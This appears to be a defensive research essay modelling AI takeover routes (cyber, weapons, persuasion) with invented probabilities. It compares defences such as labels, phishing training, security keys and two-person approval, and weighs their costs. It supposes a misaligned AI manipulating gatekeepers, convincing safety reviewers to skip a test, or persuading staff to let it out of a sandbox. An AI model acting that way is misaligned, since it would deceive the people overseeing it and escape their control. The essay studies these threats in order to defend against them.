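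An analyst could make a worse mistake by dropping the persuasion-led route and also forgetting that the other two need manipulation. The total would then be 14.5%, close to 13.75%, but protecting people from manipulation would not lower the estimate.

The opposite mistake is to count the same takeovers twice. If every route needs M, all takeovers involve persuasion, so the probability of "all scenarios involving persuasion" is the total takeover probability, 19%. Someone who added cyber at 10% and weapons at 5% to that figure would get 34%, nearly twice the correct estimate.

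This mistake is easy to make because each of the three figures is correct. An analyst can avoid it by counting only persuasion-led takeovers under the persuasion heading.

### A cyberattack that manipulates nobody

So far the example has assumed that every route needs manipulation or that only one does. The break-ins of 2026, in which AI agents got into real systems without fooling anyone, suggest something in between for cyberattacks. Suppose that the AI has a 5% chance of a cyber-led takeover by a people-free path, which doesn't depend on M, and that the cyber-led route's total probability is still 10%. The chance of a cyber-led takeover that does rely on manipulation then has to be lower than before, at about 13.2% given M. The total is

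1 − 0.95 × [1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.868 × 0.875 × 0.80)] = 19.9%.

Halving P(M) now lowers the risk estimate by about 7.5 points instead of 9.5. That is still more than twice the reduction if M mattered only to the persuasion-led route, so protecting people would keep most of its value.

| Assumption | Total risk | Points removed by halving P(M) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the persuasion-led route needs M | 21.3% | 3.4 |
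| Every route needs M | 19.0% | 9.5 |
| Every route needs M, except for a 5% people-free cyber path | 19.9% | 7.5 |
| The persuasion-led route is left out, and the other two need M | 13.75% | 6.9 |

Fault tree analysts look for such paths by listing the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. The original example has three: M with a successful cyberattack, M with a successful weapons plot, and M with a successful bid for power through persuasion. M is in all of them, so preventing M would prevent every takeover. The people-free path adds a cut set without M, so even perfect protection against manipulation would leave that path's 5% risk.

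The 5% is as invented as the other figures, since none of the break-ins of 2026 came close to a takeover.

### An AI with many paths

Much of the classic writing on AI takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it could take over very easily and in a very wide variety of ways. In an essay on the conditions under which an AI would seek power, Joe Carlsmith explains that a reluctance to lie or steal would hardly restrain such an AI, because it could probably find a path that required neither. Carlsmith is writing about the AI's own inhibitions, but the same reasoning applies to obstacles that people put in its way.

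A shared factor matters little to such an AI. Suppose that all three routes need M, as in the original example, but that the AI also has other ways to take over that manipulate nobody. Let f be the chance that at least one of these works, independently of everything else. Halving P(M) then removes

(1 − f) × 9.5 points.

This is about 4.8 points if f is 50%, 1 point if f is 90%, and 0.1 points if f is 99%. No single path would need to be very reliable for f to be high. Ten independent paths that don't involve people, each with a 20% chance of working, would put f at 89%. An AI with that many options would seldom need to manipulate people, even if it were extremely good at it.

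If every path to takeover requires manipulation, adding more paths doesn't necessarily raise the risk. An AI with a hundred plans that all require the same official's approval will fail at all of them if it can't persuade that official. The argument that many paths make takeover more likely therefore assumes that at least some of them don't depend on people, which is plausible for an AI with its own robots but much less so for one that relies on people for electricity.

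Carlsmith considers it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could become able to take over this easily, especially if AI capabilities grow very fast, but thinks that we should try to prevent it and may well succeed. An AI without this much power has to consider what would happen if it failed, and it might prefer to keep working for people. Making manipulation harder could then reduce the risk by more than the arithmetic suggests. In the example, it reduces only the chance that an attempt works, but the AI might also decide not to try if it were less likely to succeed.

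### General ability

Takeover routes would tend to succeed or fail together even if none of them needed manipulation. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI's capabilities to be highly correlated, so that a model good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at evading detection. An AI capable enough to seize a country's computers would probably be better than most at designing weapons and at politics.

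The example can include this too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is capable enough for any of the routes to work. If it is, the cyber-led route works with probability 0.20, the weapons-led route with 0.10 and the persuasion-led route with 0.16. The routes again have total probabilities of 10%, 5% and 8%, and the chance that at least one works is

0.5 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.84) = 19.8%.

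This is close to the 19.0% that results when every route needs manipulation (M). But if only the persuasion-led route needs it, halving P(M) removes 2.9 points. Evidence that the routes tend to succeed together therefore does not show that protecting people would help against all of them. To establish that, an analyst has to examine the steps of each route and identify where a person could stop the AI.

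A more realistic model would include both M and general ability, and allow more capable AIs to be more manipulative. It might also include how much access the AI has and how closely people watch it. But the number of possible links between factors grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that someone has to estimate every link the model includes, and that the extra uncertainty can cancel the link's benefit.

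### What the single event M leaves out

The example treats successful manipulation as one event, although getting a password from a help desk is very different from winning over a cabinet. If each route instead needs its own kind of manipulation, each with an independent probability of 0.4, the total goes back to 21.3%. A measure that halves the chance of manipulating cabinet ministers alone then lowers the total by 3.4 percentage points. Halving the chance for everyone lowers it by 10.3 points, slightly more than when M was a single event.

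The case for protecting people requires each takeover route to depend on manipulating someone, and a defence that covers everyone involved. It holds even if an AI that can manipulate one person can't manipulate everyone. Training for help-desk staff is unlikely to do much for ministers, and the different defences may have very different costs.

The example also assumes that the AI's other options stay the same when people become harder to manipulate. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker can learn from a hundred failed phishing attempts how to write a better one, so an analyst who treats each attempt as independent will underestimate the risk of an eventual break-in. An AI might also switch from fooling people to looking for flaws in software. If this raised the chance of the cyber path that doesn't involve people from 5% to 8%, halving P(M) would lower the risk by about 4.7 percentage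 points instead of 7.5.

Hacking and manipulation can help each other, as when an AI uses stolen messages to blackmail an official into giving it access to more systems. A standard Bayesian network can't represent this loop directly, because its arrows can never lead back to where they started. An analyst could split the process into stages, with manipulation in one stage leading to hacking in the next, but would then have more probabilities to estimate.

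Nobody has a well-founded value for P(M). Eight experts ranked five scenarios by risk for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), and almost every scenario received every rank from most to least risky.

If every route needs M and the other figures stay the same, the total risk is 4.75% when P(M) is 0.1 and 38% when it is 0.8, so the example gives almost no information about how large the risk is. But at either value, halving P(M) removes about 2.8 times as much risk as it would if only the persuasion-led route needed M. When comparing defences, it may therefore be more useful to find out which attacks can work without manipulation than to estimate exactly how manipulative an AI will be.

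## How the classification changes priorities for defence

A defender who lists persuasion as a separate route will probably worry most about an AI that wins over large numbers of people. They would test models with experiments on public opinion, spend money on labelling AI content and monitoring online platforms, and leave much of the work to election authorities. A defender who sees persuasion as a capability that every route uses will worry more about an AI that persuades gatekeepers. They would test whether an AI could talk a help desk into resetting a password, spend money on login systems and approval procedures, and give the job to security teams.

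| Measure | How it works | Routes it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and disclosures | People learn that they are dealing with an AI, or what it is trying to do | Persuasion-led, if the AI has to win over the public |
| Platform monitoring | Investigators look for groups of accounts with one hidden operator, and remove them | Persuasion-led, if the AI has to win over the public |
| Election safeguards | Officials correct false information about voting, keep paper records and audit the count | Persuasion-led, if it goes through an election; paper records also help against hacking |
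| Phishing-resistant login | The login works only on the genuine website, so a deceived employee has no password or code to give away | Cyber-led, and any other route that uses stolen accounts |
| Call-back checks | Staff end the call and ring the person back on a number they already have | All three, where the AI impersonates someone |
| Approval by two people | Nobody can take a dangerous step alone | All three, where one person's mistake would be enough |
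| Customer screening | Suppliers of dangerous materials check who is buying and why | Weapons-led |

The measures that protect gatekeepers cover more routes, as the enabler view suggests, but each stops only certain tricks. A call-back check exposes a caller who imitates the finance director's voice, but it doesn't help if an AI has persuaded the real director. Platform monitoring misses manipulation in private conversations with an assistant, because they leave no public posts to investigate. Only the company that runs the assistant can look for it there.

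Neither set of measures does much to protect ministers, generals or the heads of AI companies, although an AI might need to persuade only a few of them. People focused on mass influence may overlook this group because it is small, and security teams may overlook it because a minister who takes an adviser's advice doesn't look like the victim of an attack.

### Labels and warnings

The European Union's labelling rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot, and must label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Systems that were already on the market have a grace period until 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

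*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of label in the week before the rules took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. Without any disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no real difference, and people who saw it moved 13.1 points. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which specified what to argue for and how, and that it should hide its purpose. This group moved 6.3 points.

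The plain label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98% knew they had been talking to an AI. The longer disclosure told people something they didn't know, and they argued back more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of it had this effect, and they warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices.

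Labels also did little to make written messages less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between those labelled as written by an AI, those labelled as written by a human expert and those with no label.

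Labels on pictures work better, perhaps because a realistic picture seems to prove that something happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. The labels reduced belief in the claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, which are fairly small effects. Labels that identified the image only as AI-generated hardly changed whether people would share or respond to it.

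Even an explicit warning doesn't always help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 people choose a book to receive.

| How participants chose a book | Share who picked a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
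| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% could be due to chance. The warning may have done less than the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment because it didn't reveal the chatbot's instructions, or because people didn't mind getting a sponsored book as long as it looked good. The last row is mildly encouraging because a chatbot that hid what it was doing lost some of its influence, so an AI that needed to avoid suspicion might have to be less persuasive. But hardly anyone could identify the books the chatbot was promoting.

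Disclosing an AI's purpose protects people much better against human campaigns than against an AI trying to take over on its own behalf, because somebody has to know the purpose to disclose it. A political campaign knows what it has told its chatbot to do, and a law could require it to publish those instructions. The developer of a misaligned AI doesn't know the AI's real goals. The developer could warn users that any assistant might have hidden goals, but if every conversation carried the same warning, users still wouldn't know which advice to doubt.

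Human campaigns don't always comply either. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one study of the 2026 American midterms carried no disclosure. Some states don't require disclosure, but requiring it may not be enough. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an advertisement in the race for governor of New York that used invented dialogue for an AI-generated governor and mayor. It never mentioned AI, although state law requires political advertisers to do so.

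### Phishing training and login keys

Organisations commonly train their staff to recognise social engineering. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied how well this worked for 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on the link in an email immediately saw training material. This material was either general or about that particular email, and was either a page to read or a set of questions. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

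Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails but clicked on the eighth. The hospital also required a yearly security course, but employees who had just taken it were no better at avoiding the emails than those who had taken it long before.

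One reason is that few people paid attention. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who hadn't. They may have learned something, or they may have been more careful to begin with.

A small improvement per person is worth even less if the attacker needs only one victim. Suppose an attacker emails 50 employees, each of whom has a 10% chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one clicks is

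1 − 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

If training lowers each person's chance of being fooled to 8.3%, the attacker still succeeds 98.7% of the time. An AI could also write a different email for each employee and keep trying.

Login keys don't depend on employees noticing that they are being deceived. A security key is a small device that someone plugs into a computer and taps to log in. Each response it produces is valid only for one website's address, so an employee who is fooled by a fake login page and taps the key gives the attacker nothing that will open the real account. A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on a phone or computer.

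Google's *New research* (2019) found that none of the users who relied only on security keys fell for a targeted phishing attack during a year-long study. Codes sent by text message stopped only 76% of targeted attacks, because an attacker can trick someone into passing on a code. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 90%. TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers* reports that the study covered 350,000 attempts to hijack accounts. TechRadar's *Google reveals how it stopped phishing attacks for good* reports that Google gave keys to its own staff in early 2017 and later said that none of its 85,000 employees had since lost an account to phishing.

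This evidence is old, and Google didn't assign the keys at random. People who choose to use a key may be more careful, and attackers may prefer easier targets. But the effect is so large, and the reason so clear, that keys almost certainly stop this kind of attack much better than training does.

They do have drawbacks. When Google asked users to confirm a login with their phone, 38% didn't have the phone with them. Many organisations therefore keep a weaker login method as a fallback, which attackers can use to get around the key. Netcraft's *Phishing After Passkeys* describes a fake site that copied a login page with a passkey option and could still steal passwords, because the real service accepted those too. In *The State of Passkeys 2026*, a survey for the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, 68% of organisations were introducing or testing passkeys for employees,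 but 57% still relied on phishable methods for everyday logins.

A key protects only the login. It would not have stopped the Binance engineer who downloaded malicious code after a fake job interview, and it can't stop a legitimate user who logs in and does what an AI suggests. For a minister, the nearest equivalent would be a rule that nobody can give an AI more authority alone or at short notice. Like the key, the rule would work even if the minister noticed nothing wrong. An AI would have to persuade more people over a longer period, and some of them might notice.

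### The cost of protecting people

The number of routes a measure affects is only half of what a defender needs to know, because an important measure can still be a poor use of money. In the invented example, if every route needs manipulation, halving its chance of success, P(M), removes 9.5 points of takeover risk, and halving the chance that a cyberattack then works removes 3.5. Protecting people is the better buy if

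cost of protecting people ÷ cost of protecting computers < 9.5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 2.7.

A defender who could halve the success of cyberattacks for $10 million should therefore be willing to pay up to about $27 million to halve P(M). The ratio depends on how many routes need manipulation:

| Assumption | Points removed by halving P(M) | Points removed by halving cyber success | Protecting people is the better buy if it costs less than |
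|---|---|---|---|
| Every route needs M | 9.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 times as much |
| Every route needs M, except for a 5% people-free cyber path | 7.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 times as much |
| Only the persuasion-led route needs M | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.8 times as much |

In the second row, better computer security also halves the people-free path, from 5% to 2.5%.

The classification can therefore change what a defender should protect first. If protecting people cost 1.5 times as much as protecting computers, a defender who thought every route needed manipulation should protect people first, but one who thought only the persuasion-led route needed it should protect computers first.

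The comparison assumes that a defender can halve P(M), but phishing training made employees only about 9.5% less likely to click. If it lowered P(M) by the same proportion, from 0.4 to about 0.36, it would remove 1.8 points of risk when every route needs M. To be as good value as halving cyber success, it would have to cost about half as much. This estimate is probably too generous, since clicking on a link is a much smaller mistake than giving an AI control of a laboratory.

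Adopting one defence also makes the other less valuable. If every route needs M and a defender has already halved P(M), halving cyber success removes 1.75 points instead of 3.5, because the AI less often gets far enough for computer security to matter. Together the two measures remove 11.25 points, rather than the 13 obtained by adding their separate effects.

Many of these defences are worth having even without the risk of takeover. A hospital that buys security keys to stop ordinary criminals also gets some protection against a misaligned AI at no extra cost, and countries have other reasons to audit their elections. Comparing costs makes more sense for measures that nobody would fund without the risk of takeover, such as an independent team that checks an AI adviser's recommendations to a cabinet. These measures may also be the most neglected, because their other benefits don't justify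 their cost.

### Who is responsible

The EU code of practice divides the problem in two, which could leave a gap. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but it puts social engineering in Appendix 4.1, among the general security measures that protect a company's models from theft and unauthorised access. The only measure it names against social engineering is email filtering. It lists multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, under preventing unauthorised network access. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same goals.

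An email filter is a reasonable defence against outside hackers, but it wouldn't screen what a model tells a company's staff through the tools they use all day. Appendix 4.4 of the code treats models as a possible insider threat. The appendix recommends sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, but it doesn't mention that a model might persuade somebody to let it out. It also requires training on how to recognise insider threats, and a company could choose to cover manipulative models in that training.

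A company might assign harmful manipulation to researchers who study voters and consumers, and social engineering to a security team that looks for phishing. If a model then slowly convinced its safety reviewers that a certain test was unnecessary, the researchers might regard it as a security matter. The security team would see authorised employees making an authorised decision, so both teams could miss the problem while doing their jobs.

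Listing manipulation as a separate risk makes it harder for a company to ignore. Under the European Commission's code, companies should assign clear responsibility for managing the risks from their models and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An executive responsible for manipulation risk has a reason to ask for a budget and can be embarrassed by a failure. But the executive's team may concentrate on what it can easily measure, such as changes in public opinion, and leave the rest to others.

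If persuasion is instead a capability that every route uses, every team has to consider it. The security team asks who could be tricked into opening an account, and the biosecurity team asks which supplier an AI might deceive. These teams know their own gatekeepers far better than a central manipulation team would. But each has a more familiar problem to deal with first, and persuasion may be the easiest thing to drop when budgets are tight.

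A company could do both by making one person responsible for the risk of manipulation and giving that person the right to review how other teams deal with it. The code already suggests a suitable role: an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who monitors how the company manages its risks and isn't also responsible for developing its products. This would work only if the executive could require changes. If the executive found that the help desk accepted a familiar voice as proof of identity, but couldn't make it introduce call-back checks, the review would add very little protection.

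### Tests that serve both views

Opinion experiments are of limited use for protecting gatekeepers, and phishing exercises are of limited use for protecting elections. A test could serve both purposes if it measured what people do when an AI tries to persuade them to act, with and without a defence. The e-book study is a good model because participants made a real choice and the researchers compared several versions of the same chatbot, although people have little reason to resist a book recommendation.

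A closer test would use people with relevant experience, such as purchasing managers, laboratory suppliers and retired officials. Each would have written rules and a series of requests to approve or reject, some of which broke the rules. An AI would argue for approving every request. The researchers could randomly give some participants a warning with the AI's instructions, others a call-back procedure and others a second approver. The share of bad requests that got through would help estimate P(M) and show which defence lowered it most. If the researchers also asked participants afterwards how far they trusted the AI, the test would help with studying persuasion-led takeovers too.

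The phishing study suggests that such tests should include a group with no defence, because a change in the share of people who give in may only mean that one request was more tempting than another. The tests should also run for longer than a month. Only 9.7% of the employees clicked in the first month, and a test that stopped there would have badly underestimated how many could be fooled.

Trust takes longer to test. Researchers could have an AI advise volunteers for several months on decisions whose results the volunteers can check, and then have it recommend something that would give it more control, such as permission to act without asking. They would record how many volunteers agreed and how many looked for a second opinion first. The results matter on the separate-route view because an AI could gain power through such trust, and on the enabler view because the same trust could get it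 past a gatekeeper.

Security researchers could also run the same hacking exercise twice, once with volunteers playing the target's staff and once with nobody to contact. If AI agents succeeded almost as often without the staff, protecting staff from persuasion would do little against that kind of attack, and the money would be better spent on securing the computers. If the agents succeeded much less often, the defender should find out which staff they had fooled and protect people in those roles first.
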